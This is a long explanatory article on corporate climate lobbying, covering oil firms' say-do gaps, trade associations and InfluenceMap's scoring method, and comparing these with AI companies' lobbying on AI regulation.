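# Corporate climate lobbying as a precedent for the gap between AI companies' words and their lobbying

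## The gap between what firms say and what they lobby for

Corporate climate lobbying is the effort by companies and their trade associations to shape government climate policy. Many firms have endorsed climate science and the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming, while they or their associations opposed laws that would serve its goal. Researchers developed ways to score the gap between these firms' words and their lobbying, and investors tried to close it with audits, shareholder votes and disclosure standards. Critics now accuse companies that build advanced AI of similarly warning of grave risks while opposing some of the rules that might reduce them.

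On 12 November 2024, ExxonMobil urged President-elect Donald Trump to keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. Utility Dive reported that a spokesperson warned of "profound implications" for emissions cuts if he did not. But on the same day, the American Petroleum Institute, the country's largest oil and gas trade group, publicly asked Trump to work with Congress to rescind a fee on excess methane emissions and repeal tailpipe rules meant to encourage electric cars (Anchondo, 2024, *API urges Trump to slash regulations, revamp permitting*).

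In October 2026, executives of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, were stepping up their calls for federal AI safety rules. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) contrasted those calls with a $25 million gift from the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

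The two cases look similar, but a trade association represents its industry, while a super PAC represents its donors, and OpenAI says the Brockmans donated as private individuals. Whether either case counts as a gap between words and lobbying, and whose gap it is, depends on the definitions used.

### The treaty and the lobbyists

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement at a United Nations summit in December 2015, and it came into force in November 2016. It aims to keep the rise in average global temperature well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, assesses the published science, including how fast emissions would have to fall to meet such limits. Each country writes its own climate plan and is due to submit a new one every five years.

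The treaty lets each country choose its own policies. A government can tax carbon, cap emissions, set fuel standards for cars or subsidise clean power, and most lobbying is over these choices rather than the temperature goal. Firms are not parties to the treaty. Sullivan, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Company lobbying and climate change*, argue that companies in the countries that joined should nonetheless consider themselves bound by it, as a matter of responsibility rather than law. Endorsing the goal therefore commits a firm to little, and it can still contest any policy for meeting it.

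Much of that fighting goes through trade associations, which member firms fund to represent their industry to government. Sullivan and colleagues explain that associations appeal to firms because policymakers give more weight to a position that a whole sector seems to share. Critics say that associations also let members publicly distance themselves from controversial positions they in fact support, that large high-carbon members have undue influence, and that outsiders cannot see how an association arrives at its positions. Associations also lobby on AI policy. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted the US federal lobbyists who reported work on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business in general, had 91 of them, more than Microsoft (63) or any other client.

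Writers use "direct" and "indirect" lobbying in two incompatible ways. Sullivan and colleagues divide lobbying by channel, so direct lobbying is contact with officials and indirect lobbying works through the public, using advertising, think tanks or rallies. It is more useful for finding gaps to divide lobbying by actor, so that direct lobbying is a firm's own attempts to influence policy, including letters to officials and public campaigns, and indirect lobbying is what others do on its behalf, chiefly trade associations. An oil company's newspaper advertisement against a tax is indirect by channel but direct by actor. The usage is unsettled enough that Rory Sullivan himself, in ESG Investor's *How to develop an ESG standard*, treated "indirect lobbying" as separate from lobbying through trade associations.

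### Defining the say-do gap

A firm has a say-do gap when the policies it works for or against don't match the goals it endorses or the risks it acknowledges in public. The idea behind this term has long appeared in guidance for companies. The consistency principle in Chronos Sustainability's *Responsible lobbying principles* requires companies to align their direct and indirect policy engagement with their stated commitments, so that their public and private messages match.

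To show that a gap exists, an observer needs an endorsement, some lobbying by the firm or by others acting for it, and a reason to think that the policy in question matters to the goal. People argue most about the last of these. One way to constrain the argument is to set a policy benchmark in advance, an outside standard for judging whether a lobbying position is supportive or obstructive. Investor groups did this in March 2022 with the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which uses the 1.5°C limit as its benchmark, according to Chronos Sustainability's *New Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying calls on companies to align* (2022). Lobbying misalignment is a say-do gap that someone has measured against a stated benchmark. The term is unrelated to the "alignment" of AI models, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

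The size of the gap also depends on what a firm has endorsed. Exxon has publicly supported the Paris Agreement since 2015. The Hill's *Exxon chief presses Trump to stay in Paris climate agreement* reports that when the company's chief executive, Darren Woods, defended the treaty in 2024, he complained about the inefficiency of "stops and starts" as administrations change. A firm can want a treaty for predictability without wanting strict policy under it, so reading its endorsement as support for strict policy would overstate the gap.

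The definition does not require bad faith. Sullivan and colleagues note that inconsistency can come from weak internal governance, where one department writes the sustainability report, another deals with legislators, and nobody compares what they say.

Under this definition, the Brockman gift is a doubtful case of indirect lobbying by OpenAI. The company did not provide the money, and it says the decision to give was not its own. Critics reply that the same few people run the firm and fund the campaign, which is a fair reason to doubt those people. But accusing the company of indirect lobbying would require evidence that the group acts on its behalf.

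### Four forms

In the simplest form, *opposition by the firm itself*, a firm endorses a goal and lobbies against a policy that would serve it. This can happen long after a law has passed. Some businesses lobbied for the European Union's emissions trading system, a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases, and Sullivan and colleagues count their support among the reasons for its adoption. After the system became law, anti-regulatory lobbying weakened it. A record of positions on the original legislation alone would not include that later lobbying.

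In *opposition by association*, the firm endorses the goal while its trade association works against the policy. The firm's responsibility is harder to establish here, because companies join associations for many reasons and may lose the internal argument about climate. Associations also take mixed positions. According to Inside Climate News' *Oil Industry Asks Trump to Repeal Major Climate Policies*, the petroleum institute's 2024 requests would have removed many of the federal tools for limiting warming, but the institute also supported existing tax credits for carbon capture and hydrogen (S&P Global, 2024). It is fair to ask whether a member that knew of the conflict objected, said so in public, or left.

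*Silence* is the most debatable form. The firm endorses a goal but stays out of it when others fight the policy. Sullivan and colleagues, summarising several sets of lobbying principles, hold that neutrality is not enough for a responsible company. One could reply that a business has no duty to give legislators its opinion. The criticism is strongest when a firm lobbies hard on taxes or trade but says nothing about the one issue it calls urgent.

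In the last form, a *dispute over the instrument*, the firm backs the goal but says that this particular policy is the wrong way to reach it. The firm will often be right, since some climate and AI laws are bad. But a firm can also use this argument to try to replace a demanding policy with a weak one. Sullivan and colleagues cite research on companies that appeared to favour regulation while calling for less stringent alternatives to cut their expected compliance costs.

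### What the gap is not

A firm has a say-do gap only when its actions contradict its public statements, for example when it accepts climate science in public but funds a sceptical think tank. A firm that denies the science and lobbies against carbon taxes is consistent, so it has no such gap.

Greenwashing a product is different from saying one thing and lobbying for another. It means making misleading claims about what a company makes or emits, and the evidence for it is in factories and supply chains. A carmaker could describe its electric models honestly and still lobby against rules that would make every other carmaker build them.

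Openly announcing a change of position is also different from saying one thing and lobbying for another. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. Such an announcement closes the gap from that day on, but it does not undo earlier lobbying, and it covers only the positions that the firm admits to having changed. For example, accounts differ on whether OpenAI changed its position on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage risk. In August 2026 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI as asking for a tougher version of a law it had opposed.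 Two weeks later Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". Only the company's conduct while the bill was pending can settle which account is right.

### Two hard cases

A firm might say it favours a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, yet oppose every bill that contains one. Having chosen that policy itself, it cannot credibly object to the use of a carbon tax, but it can still object to the terms of each bill. It might say that the rate was too high, that the revenue went to the wrong place, or that the tax was added to older regulations it should have replaced. Any one of these objections may be sincere.

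The number of bills a firm has rejected then matters. If a sincere firm would find three in ten serious bills acceptable, it would reject two in a row about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), but eight in a row only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The count alone proves little, because the three in ten is invented and the bills are not independent, since a legislature may repeat the feature that the firm dislikes. It becomes persuasive evidence of insincerity if the firm never said in advance what an acceptable bill would contain, never offered amendments, and spent money opposing bills but not supporting them. A firm with that record is working against its stated goal and using the carbon tax as a talking point.

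AI companies commonly oppose state laws because they want a national one. The main issue is federal pre-emption, a national rule that stops US states from making or enforcing their own. OpenAI has taken several positions on it. In March 2025, according to Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, the company asked the Trump administration for protection from state AI bills, after years in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for regulation. That August, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor of a "patchwork" of state rules and proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant once it had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency or had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice. By July 2026 the company was promoting an approach friendlier to the states. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing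 AI safety through state and federal action*, called it "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. In September he added that OpenAI wanted mandatory national requirements and would support state legislation until Congress acted.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's state and federal positions are consistent once its request for mandatory federal rules is considered, and that its constant concern is who writes the rules. If Stan is right, the complaint against OpenAI is about influence over the rules, not inconsistency.

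A firm that says it prefers a national law is better judged by what it wants in the meantime. Its lobbying matches its words if it works for a national law that would do at least as much for the stated goal, and does not try to remove the state law before the national one exists. The forum post *AI companies' policy advocacy* (2025) charged that every leading US developer except Anthropic failed the second condition by backing pre-emption even without an adequate federal framework. On Meyer's account, OpenAI's request of March 2025 looks like a failure too. Its position of September 2026 meets both conditions as stated. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported that the company planned a more aggressive drive in Congress after the November elections. Its conduct on actual bills will be better evidence than the plan.

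As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and a sponsor of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was changing its pre-emption clause into a floor, which would let stricter state laws survive. A firm that wants national rules for the sake of safety has an obvious reason to accept a floor, but a firm that wants uniformity does not, because state rules would still vary above it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, has argued for uniformity. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law that it said "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Uniformity is a legitimate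 aim, but it is different from reducing risk, and a firm that has endorsed only risk reduction should say when it is lobbying for uniformity.

### The argument from precedent

People already compare AI companies with older industries. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* summarises research that looks to the movements against tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil companies for ways to stop an industry from capturing its regulators. Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinationals, sees AI firms using the oil and smoking industries' playbook, TechCentral.ie reports, with their greater wealth as the major difference. A resemblance in tactics does not yet show that the climate remedies would work on AI companies. For that, four premises have to hold:

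1. AI companies show the same kind of gap between words and lobbying that companies showed on climate.
2. Observers can measure that gap against a standard that the parties accept.
3. Someone has the leverage to demand that the companies close it.
4. Closing it changes policy.

The opening cases somewhat weaken the first premise, because a president's private gift is a looser tie than membership of a trade association. On the second premise, climate campaigners could start from a treaty with a temperature goal. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the one-sentence statement, signed by Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and quoted by Tanglis and O'Grady, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It sets no limit or date, and nobody could use it alone to decide whether a given bill deserved support. The third premise depends on who owns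 the companies, who buys from them and who works for them, and AI may have no equivalent of the investors who pressed oil companies.

The fourth premise is less certain than it may seem. Lobbying can affect policy, and Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that corporate lobbying made the defeat of the Waxman-Markey bill, a US plan for national emissions trading that failed in the Senate in 2010, 13% more likely, at an expected cost to society of about $60 billion. But that estimate of the opposition's effect doesn't show what would have happened if some opponents had fallen silent or changed sides. A firm can also close its gap by dropping its endorsement and continuing to lobby against the policy, which would make the firm consistent without bringing the policy any closer to passing.

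## Oil companies that backed the Paris Agreement and trade groups that fought climate policy

On 16 October 2015, six weeks before the Paris summit opened, the chief executives of ten oil and gas companies declared that their "shared ambition is for a 2°C future". The companies, which included BP, Shell, Total and Saudi Aramco, produced almost a fifth of the world's oil and gas. The executives also supported "clear stable policy frameworks consistent with a 2°C future" in the announcement, TotalEnergies' *Oil and gas CEOs jointly declare action on climate change*, but named no tax, limit or law. Stanley Reed pointed out in the New York Times that the companies had made no specific commitments and that none of the biggest American oil companies had taken part (excerpted in Society of Environmental Journalists, 2015).

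The ten belonged to the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a voluntary industry body. ExxonMobil and Chevron joined it in September 2018. Both had already endorsed the Paris Agreement, according to *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a report by Democratic staff of the House Oversight and Senate Budget committees. ExxonMobil, BP and Shell endorsed the agreement in 2015, and Chevron followed in 2016, calling it a "good first step".

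Several of the companies also endorsed a price on carbon. The European firms asked governments for one in 2015, and Bob Dudley, then BP's chief executive, called it "by far a better way to go than regulation". In 2018, ExxonMobil gave $1 million to a campaign for a federal carbon tax. The campaign's plan would also have repealed federal limits on power plant emissions and shielded companies from liability for climate change. *Big Oil's Real Agenda on Climate Change* (2019), a report by InfluenceMap, a London think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, documents the endorsements and these conditions. Endorsing a carbon price is still more specific than endorsing a temperature goal, so it is easier to compare with a company's lobbying.

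### Methane rules

Methane, the main component of natural gas, leaks from wells and pipelines. Over 20 years it is about 84 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide. In 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on methane from new oil and gas equipment, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) campaigned to remove them. In January 2017 Jack Gerard, then the API's chief executive, said, "The EPA chooses to regulate methane emissions. Why? Good question." The EPA finished rolling back the limits in August 2020.

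The EPA argued that a separate methane limit was redundant because its limits on other pollutants from the same equipment already cut methane. That may have been roughly true of new wells. But under the Clean Air Act, regulating methane directly at new sources obliges the EPA to regulate it at existing ones too. Removing the direct limit therefore removed the obligation to regulate older wells, which emitted most of the methane.

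BP took both sides on methane regulation. In November 2017 it agreed with seven other companies to "advance strong policies and regulations on methane emissions". InfluenceMap found that BP lobbied the Trump administration in 2018 to roll back the federal requirements. In a 2019 email, a BP executive described the EPA's legal theory for ending direct regulation as "aligned with our thinking but probably the first time it was said in public?" When the EPA finalised the rollback a year later, BP said that it "respectfully disagree[d]". BP may have changed its mind between the email and the final rule, but that would not explain why it lobbied for the rollback in 2018, after its public commitment.

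ExxonMobil's record is more mixed. In late 2018 it asked the administration to keep "key elements" of the rules, but InfluenceMap found that it seemed to support loosening some leak-detection requirements. Shell publicly opposed the rollback. In *Written Statement by Dr. Dylan Tanner, Executive Director, InfluenceMap* (2019), Tanner told Senate Democrats that ExxonMobil and BP, both on API's board, tacitly supported its campaign while publicly distancing themselves from it. He said they had not required API to stop lobbying for positions they claimed to reject.

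API changed its position in March 2021, two months after Joe Biden took office, and announced its support for direct regulation of methane from new and existing sources. In November 2024 it asked Trump to rescind the methane fee. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a group can accept limits on emissions and still oppose a fee on them. But the fee applied only to emissions above a threshold, so companies with low leakage would have paid little or nothing.

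### Washington State's carbon fee

In November 2018, Washington State voters rejected Initiative 1631, which would have charged $15 for each ton of carbon dioxide. The Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA) set up the campaign against it, to which BP gave $13 million and Chevron gave $500,000. The campaign argued that the measure exempted several of the state's largest polluters and would raise costs for families. The exemptions were real, and a supporter of carbon pricing could have voted no in good faith. But BP planned to do more in the state than argue the merits of one bill. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *New Joint Bicameral Staff Report Reveals Big Oil's Campaign of Climate Denial* (2024) describes a budget of $2.5 million to $4.5 million for "hard persuasion" such as television advertising, and another $2.5 million for a salmon hatchery that would associate BP with "robust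 sea life".

In a 2018 email, a Shell media manager wrote that the company had wanted to keep its status "as a global champion for a carbon price while appearing neutral" on the vote, although many inside the company thought the initiative was flawed. Shell's prepared answer to reporters was that it was not contributing to the No campaign. It then became public that money Shell had paid to WSPA was going directly to that campaign. Shell acknowledged its earlier opposition and promised not to contribute further.

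The table sets out, for these two policies, what each company said, what its association did, and how the two were connected.

| Policy and company | Company's public position | Association's action | Company's tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal methane rules: BP | Agreed in 2017 to advance strong methane regulation | API lobbied for a series of rollbacks from 2016 | Seat on API's board; also lobbied for the rollback itself |
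| Federal methane rules: ExxonMobil | Said in 2021 that it had "long advocated" federal methane regulation | The same API campaign | Seat on API's board; staff joined API's meetings with officials in 2017 and 2018 |
| Washington's carbon fee: Shell | On record in favour of carbon pricing; neutral on the vote | WSPA set up the No campaign | Payments to WSPA that went to the campaign |

Most of the evidence about the associations comes from speeches and campaigns, because US law requires lobbyists to list the subjects they worked on but not which side they took. The filings do show priorities. The House Oversight Committee's *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021) counted 153 API reports since 2015 that disclosed efforts to cut taxes for oil and gas companies, one on the Paris Agreement, and none on carbon pricing bills.

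### Cars and the Inflation Reduction Act

API opposed vehicle policy years before it asked for the repeal of tailpipe rules in 2024. In May 2018 it told a House hearing that it opposed "mandates and subsidies" for electric cars. Two months later Ben van Beurden, then Shell's chief executive, said, "We need battery electric vehicles," though he could have meant that the market should supply them. In March 2017 he had asked governments for regulations that would speed up low-carbon investment and shift consumer demand, which is much closer to what API opposed.

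The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate spending law in US history, had provisions both for and against the oil industry's interests. It created the methane fee and subsidised electric cars and renewable power, but it also raised the tax credit for carbon capture and created one for clean hydrogen, both of which oil companies could claim. API objected to the fee and the new taxes, and later asked Trump to keep those two credits. Describing API as simply for or against the law would hide these differences, and a company that agreed with API about the credits might still have disagreed with it about everything else.

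### The lobbyist's recording

On 30 June 2021 Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy thought he was talking to a recruiter, but the caller was working for Unearthed, the investigative unit of Greenpeace UK. McCoy said that a carbon tax would never pass and that supporting one gave the company "a talking point". He also said ExxonMobil preferred to let trade associations face hostile questions from Congress on its behalf.

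Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, condemned the remarks and said they in no way represented the company's position. He repeated that the company supported a carbon price. Both he and McCoy apologised for the remarks.

McCoy thought he was being considered for a job, which gave him a reason to exaggerate his own cunning, so the recording is weak evidence about what ExxonMobil's leaders intended. The company's record on actual bills is a stronger reason to doubt its support for a carbon tax. InfluenceMap reported that in 2016 ExxonMobil opposed a revenue-neutral carbon tax in Massachusetts, meaning that the state would have returned the proceeds. This was the kind of tax the company said it wanted. When asked about its lobbying on federal carbon tax bills between 2015 and 2018, ExxonMobil did not disclose what it had told legislators.

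### The subpoenaed documents

In 2021 the Democratic-controlled House Oversight Committee subpoenaed ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP, API and the US Chamber of Commerce for documents dating back to November 2015. The House investigation stalled after Republicans won the chamber, according to The Hill's *Senate, House Dems*. Democratic staff continued the work with colleagues on the Senate Budget Committee and published their findings in April 2024. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Holding Big Oil Accountable for Climate Costs* reports that the evidence comprised more than 4,500 previously undisclosed documents. Republicans did not sign the report, and Democratic staff chose which passages to quote, though the emails are the companies' own.

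In 2019 an ExxonMobil official recommended that the company press the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI) to remove references to the Paris Agreement from its documents, because he wanted to avoid language that "potentially commits" members to stronger targets and governance. Two years later the same official wrote publicly that ExxonMobil had supported the agreement since its adoption. This is good evidence that the company wanted its endorsement to carry no obligations.

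An internal BP document described a carbon tax as a way to avoid a future EPA rule on refineries. It added that the benefit to BP was "diminished for the time-being" because the Trump administration would never issue such a rule. According to a 2017 document, API's voluntary methane programme was meant partly to "stave off future regulation".

Other documents are weaker evidence than the staff's account suggests. A BP official wrote in 2017 that under the Paris Agreement "No one is committed to anything, other than to stay in the game." The staff treat this as a sign of insincerity, but it fairly, if cynically, describes a treaty that lets each country set its own plan. The case against Chevron on Paris rests partly on a 2017 email in which a Trump official sent the company talking points in favour of withdrawal. The email shows what the official hoped for, but not whether Chevron complied.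 The report also counts rising oil production as proof that support for Paris was false. Production matters for the climate, but it is not lobbying, and a company could expand output while supporting strict policy.

The documents are also a poor basis for ranking the companies. The staff say that the six organisations withheld or heavily redacted more than 4,000 documents, that Chevron largely failed to comply, and that the Chamber turned over only 24 of the documents the subpoena asked for. Many of the most damaging quotations come from BP's files, perhaps in part because BP handed over more.

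### The billion-dollar estimate

InfluenceMap estimated in March 2019 that ExxonMobil, Shell, Chevron, BP and Total together spent about $200 million a year on climate lobbying and $195 million a year on climate branding. It put their total spending on both at more than $1 billion in the three years after the Paris Agreement.

The calculation had four steps. Researchers first listed the activities that could influence climate policy or a company's climate image, following a UN guide that includes advertising, contact with officials and membership of trade associations. They then estimated what each activity cost, using lobbying registers and financial filings where these existed, and industry norms where they did not. Next they read or watched what each activity produced, such as press releases and advertisements, and scored every item from 0 (nothing to do with climate) to 1 (entirely about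 climate). Finally they sorted the spending into lobbying or branding and added it up:

climate spending = sum over activities of (cost × climate relevance)

An advertising budget of $100 million with an average relevance of 0.2 would count as $20 million. Each company's total also included its estimated share of its trade associations' climate spending. Arab News' *Energy giants spent $1bn on climate lobbying, PR since Paris* (2019) puts ExxonMobil's estimated spending at $56 million a year on branding and $41 million on lobbying.

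Chevron disagreed that its activity conflicted with the Paris Agreement, and Shell "firmly rejected" the findings. CleanTechnica's *Big Oil Invested More Than $1 Billion On Misleading Climate Lobbying* (2019) reported that companies called the figures "fanciful", and also raised doubts about the method, which relied on the best available information. Those doubts are reasonable, because staff and advertising budgets are large, companies rarely publish them, and an error in either the budget or the relevance score carries into the total.

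The $1 billion estimate covers the companies' spending on climate messages and lobbying of all kinds, so it is also a mistake to quote it as spending on obstruction. The relevance score measures only whether an item is about climate, so advertisements for and against a carbon tax would both score close to 1. InfluenceMap graded the direction of each company's lobbying separately, and the grades were poor, from E+ for BP to F for Chevron.

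The total probably also leaves some spending out. Tanner told the Senate Democrats that it excluded money for think tanks and elections. *Climate dissociations* (Dinan, Esteves and colleagues, 2025) cites research that gives a broader figure for US trade associations, putting their climate-related political spending at $3.4 billion between 2008 and 2018. Of that, $2.16 billion went on advertising and promotion and $729 million on lobbying in the narrow sense, so counting lobbying expenses alone would have missed nearly four-fifths of the spending.

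### When is a member responsible?

BP spent $13 million on a campaign against one particular measure in Washington State, so that lobbying was BP's own, whoever placed the advertisements. ExxonMobil's part in the methane rollback is nearly as clear, because the company had a seat on API's board and its staff attended the meetings with officials. It is harder to attribute an association's lobbying to a member on the basis of ordinary dues, because dues fund everything the association does, including work unrelated to climate, such as the technical and safety standards that API writes and the whole industry uses.

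Tanner argues that members should be held responsible because the arrangement benefits them. He told the senators that companies left the most negative lobbying to their associations as open opposition to climate policy became embarrassing. House and Senate committee staff reached the same conclusion from the emails. On this view, a company that remains a paying member without objecting has accepted the association's position.

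But an association with hundreds of members cannot adopt every member's policy. Tanner himself noted that the US Chamber of Commerce's climate positions were far from those of members such as Microsoft, Pfizer and UPS. He attributed this to an informal understanding that members keep quiet on issues that matter more to someone else. Although Microsoft did not write the Chamber's climate policy, it supported the Chamber with its name and dues.

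Responsibility therefore seems to depend on how much power a member had over the group's position and what it did once it knew about the conflict. The largest oil companies do badly on both counts. InfluenceMap noted that associations base fees on the size of a member's operations, and thought the five majors probably dominated most of the groups it studied. At a House hearing in October 2021, Representative Ro Khanna asked the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP America and Shell's US business whether any of them would tell API to stop opposing electric vehicles. None agreed, though a company that had argued against API's position internally and lost could have said so then with little harm to itself.

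In their defence, the companies say that the world will need oil and gas for decades and that somebody has to supply it. They also say they have cut emissions from their own operations, and the OGCI's founding members claimed a fall of about 20% in ten years. BP told shareholders in 2019 that its strategy was consistent with the Paris Agreement, that the pace of the transition was uncertain, and that it could not control the emissions from customers' use of its products. ExxonMobil argues that a single carbon price would cut emissions more cheaply than what one of its representatives called a "patchwork of literally thousands of regulations, laws and mandates". Chevron points to its investment in lower-carbon technology. API argues that markets and innovation reduce emissions better than mandates do.

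The argument about carbon pricing fails as a defence of what these companies did, though many economists would agree with it. The companies offered a carbon price as a substitute for regulation, and some of them then fought carbon pricing too, in Washington State and Massachusetts. The argument about demand explains why a company keeps producing oil, but not why BP lobbied against limits on leaks.

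### The companies in 2026

Much of the policy they fought over is now gone. In July 2025 Congress postponed the methane fee until 2034 and ended the tax credits for buyers of electric cars. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026. In February the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and with it the federal greenhouse gas limits on vehicles. API's president, Mike Sommers, had said in January that the group supported the repeal for vehicles but not for stationary sources, which include refineries and gas-processing plants.

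The companies' positions have meanwhile moved closer to those of their trade groups. BP announced in February 2025 that it would raise oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year and cut planned spending on the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year. Shell had weakened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its products a year earlier and dropped its 2035 target. ExxonMobil, whose chief executive had urged Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement, cut its planned low-carbon investment through 2030 by about a third in December 2025. Chevron had committed to less, since its net-zero goal covered only its own operations, which produce less than a tenth of its total emissions. TotalEnergies plans to increase oil and gas production until 2030 while building a large electricity business. It left API in 2021 and is the only one of the five to have done so.

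## How InfluenceMap scores corporate lobbying, and what its critics say

Congressional staff needed subpoenas to get some of the evidence against the oil companies, and nobody can investigate every large company that way. InfluenceMap, the think tank that graded the oil majors in 2019, scores companies and trade associations on what outsiders can see them asking governments for. Its database, LobbyMap, launched in 2015 and covered about 600 companies and 300 associations by September 2024.

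### From a letter to a score

The method starts with public evidence. Researchers collect material from seven kinds of source:

- company websites
- social media and other channels that the company controls
- answers to a survey by CDP, a non-profit that gathers environmental disclosures from companies
- submissions to governments, including documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests
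- reports in established news outlets
- statements by the chief executive or chair
- financial filings and transcripts of calls with investors

The companies do not have to cooperate. A firm chooses what goes into its sustainability report but has much less control over whether a regulator publishes its comments on a draft rule.

The researchers then sort the evidence under 13 questions. Four are general, such as whether the company supports climate regulation at all. Seven cover types of policy, including carbon taxes, emissions trading, renewable energy and emission standards. The last two cover how openly the company reports its own lobbying and that of its associations. The questions and sources form a grid, in which one cell might hold everything a company has told governments about carbon taxes.

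InfluenceMap scores each item in a cell from −2 to +2. When a company comments on a government proposal, +2 means strong support or a request to make the proposal stricter, +1 means general support, 0 means an unclear position, and −2 means opposition. A company gets −1 if it is unsupportive, or if it says it supports the proposal but attaches conditions that would weaken it. This score is the most useful for finding a gap between a company's words and its lobbying, because a company with such a gap will often welcome a law and ask for exemptions in the same document.

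Researchers rate each item's importance from 0 to 10, so a detailed submission outweighs a passing remark. Only evidence from the last three years contributes much to the score, and anything more than five years old doesn't count. The cells also have different weights. Submissions to governments and statements by top executives carry the most weight, and questions about specific policies carry more than general ones. These weights vary by industry, so emission standards count for more in a carmaker's score.

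Many cells are empty. Trade associations do not answer CDP's survey, for example, and a company may never have commented to a government on carbon taxes. InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* explains that InfluenceMap gives an empty cell a weight of zero and splits its original weight equally among the other cells for the same question. It does this to avoid marking a company down for staying out of policies that do not affect it.

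The weighted result is the Organization Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far a firm's direct lobbying supports science-aligned climate policy. InfluenceMap treats scores above 75 as broad support, those between 50 and 75 as mixed, and those below 50 as misalignment, which is more serious the lower the score.

### An illustrative calculation

The company, the evidence and all the weights in this example are invented. InfluenceMap's methodology page gives no formula for converting the −2 to +2 scale into a score out of 100, so the example assumes a straight line:

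score = 25 × (weighted average + 2)

On that assumption, the threshold of 50 corresponds to an average of 0, where support and opposition cancel out, and the threshold of 75 corresponds to an average of +1, or general support.

The example uses only two questions and three sources.

| Question (weight) | Website (20%) | Chief executive (40%) | Submissions to governments (40%) | Weighted average |
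|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is climate regulation needed? (30%) | +2 | +1 | No evidence | +1.40 |
| Emission standards (70%) | +1 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.36 |

The −1.4 comes from two letters to a regulator. In a recent letter, with an importance of 8, the company opposed a standard and scored −2. In an older one, with an importance of 4, it gave general support and scored +1, but the letter's age halves its weight to 2. The cell's score is therefore (8 × −2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = −1.4.

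In the first row, the empty cell's 40% weight is split equally between the other two cells, so the website counts for 40% and the chief executive for 60%. The row's average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. The second row has no empty cells, so its weights stay the same and its average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × −1.4 = −0.36. Combining the rows gives 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × −0.36 = 0.168, which converts to an Organization Score of about 54.

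A score of 54 counts as mixed. If the two questions were converted separately, the company would score 85 on the general question and 41 on emission standards. This 44-point difference is the say-do gap. It doesn't show in the overall score because an Organization Score averages a company's endorsements with its lobbying. Readers can find such a gap only by comparing the rows of the grid, which they can do because InfluenceMap publishes the evidence in each cell.

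The example also shows how missing evidence can raise a company's score. If the two letters had never become public, their cell would be empty and its weight would pass to the website and the chief executive. The second row's average would rise to +0.4, and the Organization Score would rise by 13 points to about 68. InfluenceMap writes that a lack of information has "no net impact" on a company's results. That is fair when the company has done nothing on the question, but when it has lobbied in private, the missing weight goes to its friendlier public statements.

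### Trade associations, activity and grades

InfluenceMap scores trade associations the same way it scores companies. It then combines the results into a Relationship Score for each company, which measures how far the company's associations support science-aligned climate policy. It weights each association by the strength of the company's tie to it and by the association's power in its own jurisdiction. The tie is rated from 1 to 10, and the rating is higher if the association is small, if the company sits on its board, or if one of the company's senior executives helps to lead it. Power is rated from 0 to 10, based partly on asking businesspeople, policymakers and campaigners. A board seat at a powerful association that opposes science-aligned policy can therefore outweigh membership of several small associations that support it.

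A company's grade combines its Organization Score and its Relationship Score, while an association's grade depends on its Organization Score alone. There are 16 grades, most of them five points wide. A+ begins at 95, B at 75 and D+ at 50, and F covers everything below 25.

Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition that presses the largest corporate emitters, applies the same thresholds when it includes the grades in its public benchmark of those companies. InfluenceMap's method for the benchmark (2024) treats grades from A+ to B as meeting the investors' criterion, B- to D+ as partly meeting it, and D to F as failing. A few judgements about individual lobbying letters could decide whether a company scores 49 and fails or scores 51 and partly meets the criterion.

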